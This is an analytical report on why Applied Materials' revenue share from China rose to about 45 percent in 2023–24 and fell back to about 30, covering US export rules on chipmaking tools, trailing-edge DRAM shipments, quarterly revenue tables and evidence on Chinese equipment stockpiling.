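# Applied Materials' China revenue share during the mature-node buildout of 2023 and 2024

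## Applied Materials, mature-node chips and the US export rules

Applied Materials, a California company, is the largest US maker of chipmaking equipment. Customers in China supplied more than 40 percent of its revenue from late 2023 to spring 2024, up from 17 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2023. The share rose even though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, had tightened its rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Those rules were aimed at factories for the most advanced chips, and Chinese companies were building factories for older ones.

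Applied Materials' China revenue share is its revenue from customers located in China divided by its total revenue for the same period. Revenue from China includes sales to foreign companies' factories there. The share can rise because sales to China grow or because sales elsewhere shrink.

### What Applied sells

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it lays a thin film on a silicon wafer, prints a pattern on the film with light, and etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. At some stages it also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, or polishes the wafer flat. Applied sells machines for most of this work: deposition, etching, epitaxy (growing a crystalline layer), ion implantation, polishing, and measuring and inspecting wafers to catch defects.

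Applied Materials does not sell lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, so the best-known restriction, the Dutch refusal to let ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines go to China, does not cover any of its products. The controls that matter to Applied are those on deposition, etch and the other chipmaking steps. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which collected sales data from the industry, counts Applied among five toolmakers that together hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market. The others are Lam Research and KLA in the US, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, which alone has about 83 percent of the lithography market.

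Applied's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of October. In the final quarter of fiscal 2023, according to Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), chipmaking systems brought in $4.88 billion of the company's $6.72 billion in revenue. Services brought in $1.47 billion, and equipment for making display screens brought in most of the rest. The service business depends on machines that Applied has already sold. There were more than 48,000 of these at the time, and 16,600 were under service agreements. Customers renewed about 90 percent of their subscriptions. A machine shipped to a Chinese factory can therefore earn Applied money in China for years afterward, as long as the rules allow the company to send engineers and spare parts.

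Applied Materials calls most of its business with makers of older chips ICAPS, short for internet of things, communications, automotive, power and sensors. In the company's *Q1 Fiscal 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), chief executive Gary Dickerson said it had set up a dedicated ICAPS team five years earlier and had since released more than 20 products for these customers. He said they depend less on shrinking chip features and focus more on new structures and materials. ICAPS revenue does not measure China revenue, because the category is based on customer type rather than region. It also excludes memory. When a Chinese factory orders machines to make an older kind of memory chip, Applied counts the sale under DRAM.

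### Mature and advanced nodes

A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Engineers name nodes in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that pack more transistors into the same area and use less power for the same computing. The dividing line that matters here is a legal one. BIS drew it in October 2022 and summarized it in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). A chip counts as advanced if it meets one of these thresholds:

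- **Logic** (processors and other chips that compute): 16 or 14 nanometers or below, with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon.
- **DRAM** (working memory): 18 nanometers half-pitch or less, the half-pitch being half the distance between neighboring lines in the memory array.
- **NAND flash** (storage that keeps data without power): 128 or more layers of memory cells stacked on top of each other.

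Mature-node chips are logic chips older than the 16/14-nanometer generation. DRAM older than its own threshold is usually called trailing-edge DRAM. The House Select Committee on the CCP divides mature logic chips into "legacy" chips, which are above 40 nanometers, and "foundational" chips, which run from 40 nanometers down to the 16/14-nanometer threshold. BIS tends to use "legacy" for all chips that are not advanced.

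These lines are less precise than they look. After the first rule came out, a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, and that a factory can pass a wafer through the same machine several times to make features finer than the machine was meant for. BIS agreed. Its revised rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tied the term to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap and explained how to calculate the half-pitch of a DRAM chip. BIS changed the DRAM definition again in December 2024.

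Mature-node chips use older technology, but they cost less than newer chips, can be more durable, and are still used in cars, industrial machinery and consumer devices. They also go into weapons and surveillance systems, which is one reason the sales became a political issue in Washington.

### Why China was building mature-node factories

China's government wanted its own chip industry well before the US tried to restrict it. Its leaders describe the goal as "independent and controllable," and the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, says they have pursued it for decades. A 2015 roadmap under the "Made in China 2025" program set dates for Chinese-made lithography machines, including a 2025 target that China missed.

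The state backed the aim with a great deal of money, mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts the fund's first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, at a combined $52 billion, and its third, which focused particularly on Chinese toolmakers, at $48 billion or more. In addition, the committee cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. None of these totals separates mature-node factories from advanced ones, so they show that the industry had ample backing but not how much of it went to each kind of plant.

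Three chipmakers stand out among those this national effort supports. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes logic chips to other companies' designs, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash.

Applied Materials attributed China's investment in mature nodes to unmet demand. In prepared remarks to investors in November 2023, chief financial officer Brice Hill said China's share of global chip manufacturing capacity was still far below its share of global chip demand. He added that until their yields improved, Chinese factories would get fewer working chips from their installed capacity than the industry average, so they would need more equipment for the same output. Applied had an obvious interest in telling investors that demand would last, though the argument is reasonable. The export controls probably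 also encouraged investment in mature nodes, since a Chinese company that could no longer equip an advanced factory with US tools could still equip a mature one.

China would have to buy most of the equipment abroad. According to the committee, Chinese toolmakers held only 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from October 7, 2022. Three parts were important for a company like Applied. First, BIS added certain advanced chipmaking tools to the Commerce Control List, its catalog of restricted goods, and required a license to send them anywhere in China. Second, it required a license for any item under its jurisdiction, including ordinary ones, if the exporter knew the item would help make chips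 at a Chinese factory that produced advanced chips. Third, it required "US persons" (American companies and individuals) to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China by shipping or servicing even foreign-made equipment. BIS would start from a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories and judge applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the list of controlled tools, with effect from November 17. The new entries covered many kinds of equipment that Applied sells, including epitaxy machines, etchers for the newest transistor designs, several types of deposition equipment, and annealing and cleaning tools. They also covered some of ASML's lithography machines. The same rule narrowed some controls, after commenters complained that the 2022 wording caught machines in everyday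 use at mature nodes. One pointed out that factories had used chemical vapor deposition of tungsten for more than two decades, on processes of 90 nanometers and larger. In many entries BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar wording, so that the controls would depend on a machine's intended use. It also dropped an entry for a type of cobalt deposition. BIS judged that the newly listed tools were, with limited exceptions, useful only for advanced logic. Applied told investors that the October changes would have no material additional effect on its business.

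The third rule came on December 2, 2024, after Applied's China revenue share had peaked, so it cannot explain the rise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors need. The rule also covered certain equipment that companies make outside the US with American technology or with any American chips inside. That mattered more to Applied's foreign competitors than to Applied, whose US exports were already under BIS jurisdiction. A companion rule, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 organizations to the agency's blacklist, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies.

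### Controls on tools and controls on buyers

The US export rules restrict Applied's shipments in two ways. Country-wide controls apply to types of machine. If an etcher meets the technical description on the Commerce Control List, Applied needs a license to ship it to any customer in China, whatever the customer plans to make. Other controls apply to particular buyers or factories, and they can block a machine that Applied could freely ship to another address in the same city.

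The buyer-based approach relies mainly on the Entity List, which names organizations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies have reasonable cause to believe are involved in, or pose a significant risk of, activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. US suppliers need a license to ship controlled items to a listed organization, and each entry sets out how officials will review applications. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who is listed. BIS explained in the 2022 rule that the committee adds a name by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

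How much an Entity List listing restricts a company depends on the policy BIS uses to review license applications. BIS listed SMIC in 2020 but, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, gave it a permissive review policy and went on to grant licenses for chipmaking equipment.

The factory-based control in the 2022 rule depends on what the exporter knows about production at a particular site, rather than on a list of names. BIS reads "facility" to mean a building, because a company may run advanced and mature production lines at the same location. Equipment makers asked the agency to publish a list of the advanced factories so that they wouldn't have to identify them themselves. BIS said it also preferred to name entities, but that any such list would be incomplete and exporters would still have to investigate their customers.

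For most of Applied's mature-node business, the rules together meant that a mature-node tool sold to an unlisted Chinese factory generally needed no license. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter who had asked about two broad categories of less sensitive chipmaking and testing equipment that they "remain uncontrolled to China generally." The factory-based control did not apply if the exporter knew that a machine in those categories would be used only at a facility making older chips. Many of these machines are node-agnostic, meaning a factory can use them for mature and advanced chips alike, so the need for a license depended on the machine's destination rather than its capabilities. Spare parts for machines already running in a mature-node factory generally needed no license either, which protected Applied's service contracts there.

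Under the conditions BIS attached, an exporter needed a license if it knew that its equipment would make chips in China but did not know at which node. Getting a signed statement from the customer was good practice but did not settle the question, and a company that deliberately avoided finding out would be breaking the rules. Separate restrictions on military buyers still applied.

BIS was also much stricter about exports that would help China make its own tools. Applied could ship a finished etcher to an unlisted factory making chips for cars, but a supplier needed a license to send listed components to a Chinese company building etchers, even for mature nodes. Commenters asked BIS to exempt older equipment from that restriction, but it refused, arguing that a Chinese tool industry would eventually make the controls on advanced factories useless.

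## How China's share rose to 45 percent and fell back to about 30

China supplied 17 percent of Applied's revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2023 and 45 percent in the same quarter a year later. The share fell to 30 percent by October 2024 and stayed between 25 and 35 percent through July 2026. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars, from the company's earnings releases. "Elsewhere" is total revenue minus China revenue.

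| Fiscal quarter | Ended | China | Elsewhere | Total | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | Jan 29, 2023 | 1,145 | 5,594 | 6,739 | 17.0% |
| Q2 2023 | Apr 30, 2023 | 1,405 | 5,225 | 6,630 | 21.2% |
| Q3 2023 | Jul 30, 2023 | 1,734 | 4,691 | 6,425 | 27.0% |
| Q4 2023 | Oct 29, 2023 | 2,963 | 3,760 | 6,723 | 44.1% |
| Q1 2024 | Jan 28, 2024 | 2,997 | 3,710 | 6,707 | 44.7% |
| Q2 2024 | Apr 28, 2024 | 2,831 | 3,815 | 6,646 | 42.6% |
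| Q3 2024 | Jul 28, 2024 | 2,153 | 4,625 | 6,778 | 31.8% |
| Q4 2024 | Oct 27, 2024 | 2,136 | 4,909 | 7,045 | 30.3% |
| Q1 2025 | Jan 26, 2025 | 2,243 | 4,923 | 7,166 | 31.3% |
| Q2 2025 | Apr 27, 2025 | 1,774 | 5,326 | 7,100 | 25.0% |
| Q3 2025 | Jul 27, 2025 | 2,548 | 4,754 | 7,302 | 34.9% |
| Q4 2025 | Oct 26, 2025 | 1,964 | 4,836 | 6,800 | 28.9% |
| Q1 2026 | Jan 25, 2026 | 2,095 | 4,917 | 7,012 | 29.9% |
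| Q2 2026 | Apr 26, 2026 | 2,087 | 5,823 | 7,910 | 26.4% |
| Q3 2026 | Jul 26, 2026 | 2,506 | 6,609 | 9,115 | 27.5% |
| Q4 2026 | Oct 25, 2026 | – | – | 10,410 | – |

Applied rounds revenue shares to whole percentages. It reported China's share as 27 and 28 percent for the second and third quarters of fiscal 2026, slightly above the exact figures. The last row has only a total, from Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). China's full-year share was 27 percent in fiscal 2023, 37 percent in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025.

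### What drove the rise

China revenue grew throughout fiscal 2023, but most of the growth came in the final quarter. Revenue rose by $260 million in the April quarter, $329 million in the July quarter, and $1,229 million in the quarter that ended in October 2023. The October quarter's rise accounted for two-thirds of the increase between January 2023 and January 2024.

Total revenue barely changed between those two January quarters, which makes them easy to compare. In its February 2024 results, Applied Materials (2024) reported that China revenue rose by $1,852 million over the year. Revenue from everywhere else fell by $1,884 million. Taiwan accounted for three-quarters of that decline, as revenue there fell by $1,409 million to $559 million. Sales also fell by $292 million in the United States and $163 million in Europe. Japan was the only region besides China where sales grew.

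Both changes pushed the share up. If revenue elsewhere had held steady at $5,594 million, China's share in the January 2024 quarter would have been:

2,997 ÷ (2,997 + 5,594) = 34.9 percent

If China revenue had held steady while revenue elsewhere fell as it did, the share would have reached only 24 percent. Growth in China therefore caused most of the 28-point rise, but about 10 of those points would not have been gained without the slump elsewhere.

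That slump came mostly from leading-edge logic, a different part of the chip industry. Chief financial officer Brice Hill said on the November 2023 earnings call that demand for leading-edge logic equipment was weak and would stay weak for another quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. An analyst on the call pointed out that Applied's largest customer in Taiwan planned to cut its capital spending from more than 40 percent of its revenue to somewhere in the 30s. China had become nearly half of Applied's business partly because Taiwan was buying so little.

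Starting from the January 2023 quarter also makes the rise look steeper than it was. That quarter began about three weeks after the October 2022 controls, which immediately stopped Applied from servicing some of its machines in China. Hill said this had shrunk the service business and hurt its margins. Chief executive Gary Dickerson told investors that the 27 percent share for fiscal 2023 was down slightly from the year before. Measured from the fiscal 2022 level, the rise to 45 percent is closer to 17 points than 28. Some of the growth during 2023 was probably a recovery from the initial effect of the controls, though Applied didn't say how much.

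### Mature-node logic and DRAM

Applied does not publish its China revenue by type of chip, so the evidence for the split between mature-node logic and memory is what Hill told investors. According to MarketBeat, he said most of the China business was ICAPS, Applied's mostly mature-node category, and described a long list of Chinese customers and factory projects across the country. But he said China was less than half of the ICAPS market. Worldwide, ICAPS equipment sales had grown by more than 40 percent in 2022 and even faster in 2023.

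In the prepared remarks that Applied Materials published for the November 2023 call, Hill said China revenue had grown "largely due to" extra shipments of equipment for trailing-edge DRAM, worth close to $500 million. China revenue rose by $1,229 million from the previous quarter, so these shipments made up about 41 percent of the increase, less than "largely" suggests.

The extra DRAM shipments continued. In February 2024, Hill said $500 million was probably a good estimate for each of three quarters, the two that had just ended and the one then under way, according to Insider Monkey's *Applied Materials, Inc. (NASDAQ:AMAT) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). That makes about $1.5 billion. Applied's China revenue over the same three quarters was $8,791 million, so other sales made up roughly five-sixths of its China revenue at the peak.

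Taking the extra DRAM out of both China revenue and total revenue gives the share that Applied would have reported without it in the January 2024 quarter:

(2,997 − 500) ÷ (6,707 − 500) = 40.2 percent

The DRAM shipments therefore raised China's share from about 40 percent to about 45. The rise to 40 percent came from growth in other sales to China, which Hill's description suggests were mainly for mature-node logic, and from the decline in Taiwan and elsewhere. The remaining China revenue also included services, display equipment and ordinary memory sales.

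Applied's DRAM equipment sales rose from about $670 million in the January 2023 quarter, or 13 percent of its chipmaking systems revenue, to about $1.67 billion a year later, or 34 percent. The extra shipments to China account for about half of that increase, and other DRAM sales account for the rest.

Hill partly explained the timing when an analyst asked why DRAM sales had been so strong. He said some of the equipment had gone to customers in China whose manufacturing process was "recently clarified to be within the rules." He did not name the customers or say who had clarified this or when.

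The dates fit poorly with one possible explanation for the shipments, the half-pitch calculation for DRAM in BIS's October 2023 rule. The rule took effect on November 17, after Applied had shipped the first $500 million of equipment. Hill also said the China business had grown "as expected" that quarter, which suggests Applied had planned the shipments before BIS published the rule. Guidance that BIS gave companies earlier in 2023 would fit better, but Hill said nothing on the call to confirm that it was the reason.

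If customers had been waiting for an answer, some of the peak came from several months of delayed orders arriving together. The peak would then be a poor guide to how much DRAM equipment China would keep buying.

### Did the share "normalize"?

On the November 2023 call, Hill told investors to expect the China share to return to its "normal average" of around 30 percent. Chris Caso, an analyst at Wolfe Research, asked whether this would happen because other business grew or because China revenue shrank. Hill replied that the DRAM shipments would stay high for one more quarter and then slow down.

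Three months later he revised the timing, according to Insider Monkey, saying he expected DRAM shipments to China to remain elevated for another quarter before China's share fell to around 30 percent over the rest of the year. He also expected some "digestion" in ICAPS and in China, meaning that customers would buy less while they absorbed the equipment from two years of very fast growth.

The revised forecast was right. Applied Materials (2024) reported a share of 43 percent for the April quarter in its May results, 32 percent for the July quarter in its August results, and 30 percent for the October quarter in its November results.

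His original explanation is weaker, because ending the extra DRAM shipments could lower the share only from 44.7 to 40.2 percent, about a third of the way to 30. The next table breaks down the fall from the January quarter to the October quarter of 2024, assuming that the extra $500 million disappeared completely.

| Change, applied in order | China share afterward | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share, January 2024 quarter | 44.7% | |
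| Extra DRAM shipments end (−$500 million) | 40.2% | 4.5 |
| Other China revenue falls (−$361 million) | 36.5% | 3.7 |
| Revenue elsewhere grows (+$1,199 million) | 30.3% | 6.2 |

Growth outside China was the largest of the three factors, accounting for slightly less than half of the fall in China's share. It contributed 6.2 points, or 6.8 if it is calculated first. Taiwan, which had done the most to raise China's share earlier, contributed $725 million of this growth, the most of any region, and the United States contributed $394 million.

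Applied had reason to expect this, because Dickerson had forecast stronger demand from leading-edge logic customers in 2024 on the same November 2023 call. Management expected the other business to recover, but when Caso suggested that this explained the falling share, Hill pointed to DRAM instead.

After China's share "normalized," Chinese customers were still buying more from Applied than they had before the extra DRAM shipments. In the July 2023 quarter, the last before Applied reported those shipments, China's share was 27 percent. In the October 2024 quarter it was 30 percent, but China revenue was 23 percent higher than in the July 2023 quarter and 87 percent higher than in the January 2023 quarter.

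### Is 30 percent a fair baseline?

Hill said in February 2024 that China had averaged about 30 percent of revenue over many years, and later figures are roughly consistent with that. China supplied 32 percent of revenue over fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined, even with the three peak quarters included.

Quarterly shares varied widely around the annual average, though. China's share was 27 percent for fiscal 2023 as a whole, but 17, 21, 27 and 44 percent in the individual quarters. Fiscal 2025 had no comparable surge, but its quarters still ranged from 25 to 35 percent. China revenue fell to $1,774 million in the April 2025 quarter, the first full quarter after BIS's December 2024 rules, then rose 44 percent in the next quarter. With swings that large, a single quarter is very weak evidence of a rule's effect or of underlying demand.

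Treating 30 percent as normal is also a problem because a many-year average measured in early 2024 includes years before October 2022 in which Chinese factories could still buy American tools for advanced chips. If the share returned to its old level without those sales, other Chinese purchases, mostly for mature nodes, had to replace them. The same percentage may therefore reflect a different mix of sales.

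### China revenue in dollars through 2026

China revenue fell after the peak but stayed above its level before the October 2023 jump. It averaged about $2.2 billion a quarter from the July 2024 quarter through the July 2026 quarter, with no clear trend, compared with $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion before the jump and $2.8 billion to $3.0 billion at the peak.

Applied Materials (2025) reported China revenue of $8,529 million for fiscal 2025, 16 percent less than in fiscal 2024 but 18 percent more than in fiscal 2023. Total revenue still rose 4 percent in fiscal 2025 because revenue from Taiwan grew from $4,010 million to $6,857 million.

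Fiscal 2026 started much the same way, with Applied Materials (2026) reporting China revenue of $2,095 million for the January quarter, 30 percent of the total. China revenue was almost unchanged in the April quarter, at $2,087 million, but its share fell to 26 percent because total revenue had grown by $898 million (Applied Materials, 2026). Management attributed the growth to spending on AI computing, which needs leading-edge logic and high-bandwidth memory.

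In the July 2026 quarter, Applied Materials (2026) reported $2,506 million in revenue from China, less than 2 percent below the $2,548 million of a year earlier. China's share still fell from 35 percent to 27.5 percent, because revenue elsewhere had grown by 39 percent. The share was also lower than in the October 2024 quarter, even though Applied's sales in China had risen by $370 million since then.

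Applied's sales in China held steady in dollar terms in 2026, and China's share of its revenue fell because its sales elsewhere grew. Applied could still have been losing ground to competitors in China if the Chinese equipment market was growing, but China's share of the company's revenue doesn't show whether that happened.

Morningstar reported total revenue of $10.41 billion for the final quarter of fiscal 2026, up 53 percent from a year earlier. China revenue would have had to exceed $3.1 billion to make up 30 percent of that, more than in any quarter of the 2023–24 surge.

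### The effect on gross margin

Sales to China were also more profitable than average. Applied's adjusted gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 47.3 percent in the October 2023 quarter. Asked what would happen when the China share fell, Hill said China's 44 percent share of revenue had probably added about one percentage point to the margin, according to MarketBeat.

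His numbers are slightly inconsistent. In the same answer he put the underlying margin, without unusual market effects, at 46.6 or 46.7 percent, which implies a gain of only 0.6 or 0.7 points. On revenue of $6,723 million, the two estimates of the gain amount to about $40 million to $67 million for the quarter. Applied's adjusted operating income that quarter was $1,984 million, so most of the profit did not depend on the extra margin.

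Hill did not explain why the China mix was more profitable. When discussing services, however, he said Applied had lost some higher-margin business with smaller customers because of the 2022 restrictions. China's many new chipmakers may likewise have been more profitable customers because they had less bargaining power than the few giant companies that buy most leading-edge equipment.

As China's share of revenue fell, Applied's margin dropped by less than a full point, from 47.9 percent in the January 2024 quarter to 47.5 percent in the October 2024 quarter. Hill said accounting changes had added about 0.4 points to the January figure. Hill had also said that Applied was cutting costs and raising prices to reflect the value of its products, which may have offset some of the benefit lost as China's share fell. By July 2026, with China at 27.5 percent of revenue, the adjusted gross margin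 had reached 50.4 percent.

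## Whether Chinese customers were stockpiling

A common explanation for the surge in Applied's China revenue is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling equipment before Washington could cut off their supply. People have used "stockpiling" to mean three things: buying machines and leaving them in storage, installing machines earlier than planned for fear of new controls (pull-forward), and building more factory capacity than demand could fill (overbuilding). A chipmaker can do all three at once, but each should leave different evidence.

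| | Installation | Utilization | Service revenue | Later orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in storage | Capacity grows more slowly than spending | Normal, because stored machines don't count as capacity | Almost none until installation | Fall when buyers start using what they have stored |
| Pull-forward | Capacity grows ahead of plan | Dips, then recovers as demand catches up | Arrives early | Fall by about the amount bought early, unless buyers still fear new rules |
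| Overbuilding | Capacity grows in step with spending | Stays low | Lags the number of machines, because idle ones need fewer parts | Fall and stay low, while chip prices drop |

### How much equipment China bought

In November 2024 the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP sent Applied and the other four big toolmakers the *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024). It cited "alarming reports" that China was buying more chipmaking equipment than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan combined, and asked each company for its China revenue, its 30 largest Chinese customers and the models it had shipped. The leaders were worried about a "rapid buildout" of Chinese chipmaking, which implies that customers were using the equipment more than stockpiling it.

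Such comparisons usually rely on SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, which adds up what suppliers bill customers in each region. The annual figures below are in billions of dollars and include testing and packaging equipment. They come from SEMI (2023), SEMI (2024), SEMI (2025) and SEMI (2026).

| Year | China | Change | World | China's share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28.3 | −5% | 107.6 | 26% |
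| 2023 | 36.6 | +29% | 106.3 | 34% |
| 2024 | 49.6 | +35% | 117.1 | 42% |
| 2025 | 49.3 | −0.5% | 135.1 | 36% |

The committee's comparison was probably right for mid-2024. China's share of world billings reached 46 percent in the second quarter, according to Asia Economy's *Q2 Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Up 4% YoY*. The comparison was slightly off for 2024 as a whole, because Korea, Taiwan and North America together spent $50.8 billion, slightly more than China. In 2025 they spent $68.2 billion, far more than China.

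Applied answered the charge that China was buying too much by pointing to the gap between the country's share of chip capacity and its share of chip demand. On the November 2023 call, Hill added that Chinese chipmakers were "a long way" from self-sufficiency and had government incentives to pursue it. He also said that mature-node chipmakers everywhere used to be able to buy second-hand factories and machines, but the supply had run out and they now had to buy new ones.

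Applied did not quantify the gap between China's capacity and its demand. The argument also concerns how much equipment China might eventually want, so it can't explain why purchases jumped in one quarter.

### Were machines left in storage?

In late 2023, SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, attributed China's spending to strong demand for mature-node technology, according to EPP Europe (2023). But about a year later, All About Industries wrote that SEMI suspected China was stockpiling most of its purchases in case the US and Europe tightened their rules again.

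Early reports of full warehouses offer little support for a figure as high as "most." Pan's *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article from February 2023, cited two unnamed people in the supply chain. One said a Beijing company had filled several large warehouses, but that company made chip equipment and was storing materials and components. The other, a buyer based in Tokyo, said some companies were ordering more equipment and parts than their production plans required. The article acknowledged "little hard data" showing stockpiling. *China, the vulnerable?*, a press column from November 2023, claimed that China had bought more machines than it could use in the near future, but the warehouse it described was hypothetical.

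The best direct evidence came much later, from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said SMIC had bought some critical machines in advance but did not yet have the supporting equipment (Pan and Goh 2026, for Reuters). Machines it already owned might therefore not add capacity that year. SMIC planned to spend about as much in 2026 as in 2025, $8.1 billion, but to add monthly capacity for 40,000 12-inch wafers instead of 50,000. Some of its equipment was evidently not yet in use, although capital spending also pays for buildings and the cost of capacity varies by process.

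That falls well short of showing that most of the equipment was in storage. SMIC's monthly capacity rose from 796,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the third quarter of 2023 to 1,059,000 at the end of 2025. A company that was storing most of its purchases could hardly have expanded by a third in a little over two years. Zhao's remark also concerned 2026, and he did not say who had made the waiting machines.

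Applied's service business could in principle provide another check, because machines in storage don't need maintenance. Worldwide service revenue grew 8 percent in the year to January 2024, according to Insider Monkey, and so did the number of machines under service agreements. But Applied didn't report either figure separately for China. Its annual split for the country combined services with display equipment, which together made up 7 percent of company revenue in fiscal 2023, while chipmaking systems sold there made up 20 percent.

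### Did customers buy early?

The evidence for pull-forward is stronger. In November 2023, SMIC raised its planned capital spending for the year from about $6.35 billion to $7.5 billion. Zhao said that geopolitics had complicated shipping times and that SMIC would let suppliers deliver sooner, which meant much more equipment would arrive before the end of the year than forecast. Pan (2023), in another *Tech war* article, described this as hoarding, but Zhao said the machines were for factories already under way, which is pull-forward.

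SMIC's haste was too small to explain Applied's surge. Zhao said about 75 percent of the $7.5 billion would go to equipment, according to DIGITIMES. Applying the same percentage to the increase gives:

($7.50 billion − $6.35 billion) × 0.75 = about $0.86 billion

All of SMIC's suppliers had to share that amount. Applied's China revenue alone rose by $1.23 billion in the October 2023 quarter, which ended before SMIC announced the change. Machines that arrived in November and December would have counted toward Applied's next quarter, when its China revenue rose by only $34 million. Other chipmakers may have hurried too.

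Chinese customs data also point to early buying, especially of lithography machines. Imports of chipmaking tools reached nearly $5 billion in June and July 2023, 70 percent more than a year earlier, as Dutch and Japanese licensing rules approached, TechPowerUp reported. In September, imports of ASML lithography machines from the Netherlands reached $1.3 billion, according to DIGITIMES. Buyers of those machines had a known deadline, whereas most of Applied's mature-node business faced none. But a factory that rushes to buy lithography machines will also need deposition and etching equipment.

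The later customs figures show a large rise in imports partly because 2023 was weak. Mobile World Live (2024) reported that imports rose 44 percent in the first seven months of 2024, from $18 billion to $25.9 billion, and called it stockpiling. Imports in the same months of 2022, before the October controls, were $21.6 billion, so the rise over two years was 20 percent.

Some analysts assumed Chinese customers were stockpiling. In October 2023 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said China had decided to buy all the equipment it could "for as long as it can buy it," according to SemiWiki. On Applied's February 2024 call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research referred to Chinese DRAM orders that had been "pulled forward due to the sanctions." Hill answered the rest of the question but did not address that claim. He had earlier explained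 that some of these customers had only recently been found to comply with the rules, which suggests their orders were late rather than early.

Applied's broader reply was that its Chinese business came from many customers working on many separate factory projects. This makes coordinated stockpiling less likely, but it is weak evidence against early buying, because every customer faced the same risk of new US rules and could have rushed its orders. Project delays are better evidence against early buying. Hill said in November 2023 that some ICAPS customers had postponed equipment for new factories, although he described this as a worldwide pattern and did not say how many of those customers were Chinese.

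### What happened to later orders

China spent almost exactly as much on equipment in 2025 as in 2024. Its spending should have dropped sharply by then if it had simply bought two or three years' worth of equipment early. Fortune (2025) had suggested in February 2025 that the rush might ease. In the first quarter of 2026, China spent $10.99 billion, up 7 percent from a year earlier but down 16 percent from the previous quarter, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026* (2026). In July 2026, SEMI (2026) forecast that growth in China would slow that year after several years of high spending, but that the country would remain the largest equipment market through 2028.

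A steady total doesn't rule out early buying, because if customers order a year ahead every year, sales stay high until they stop worrying. SMIC exceeded its spending plan again in 2025 because strong customer demand, changes in the external environment and longer delivery times led it to buy equipment for planned capacity early, according to 業績會第一現場's transcript of the company's earnings call, *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* (2026). Long delivery times give customers a reason to order early even if they don't fear sanctions. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) reported that some machines took 12 to 24 months to arrive by August 2026.

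Applied's sales are a poor test of whether Chinese customers were using up stockpiled equipment. Its China revenue fell 16 percent in fiscal 2025, while China's total spending on chipmaking equipment barely changed in calendar 2025. Chinese factories were still buying, but less of the money went to Applied. US restrictions and Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers may both have contributed. In 2026 SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, and the head of AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, went on state television to urge chipmakers to try more Chinese equipment on their production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*.

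### Did China build too many factories?

In late 2023 there were good reasons to think Chinese customers were stockpiling. SMIC (2023) reported using only 77.1 percent of its capacity in the third quarter. On Applied's November call, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley pointed out that utilization at Chinese foundries was already low and falling, yet they still seemed to be spending heavily. Hill agreed that utilization had "come down a little bit," in China and at ICAPS customers generally. Three months later he predicted some "digestion" of the new capacity.

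Applied's defense was that many of the factories were new and still had low yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work). For example, a new factory with a 60 percent yield would need one and a half times as much equipment as an established one with a 90 percent yield to produce the same number of working chips.

Poor yields are a sound reason for buying more machines, but they don't explain low utilization. Utilization measures how much of the installed capacity is running, and a factory with poor yields has to run more wafers to fill the same orders, which raises utilization. Hill's other point, that the projects were at an early stage, is a better explanation. SMIC's shipments rose 9.5 percent that quarter, and utilization fell only because capacity grew faster.

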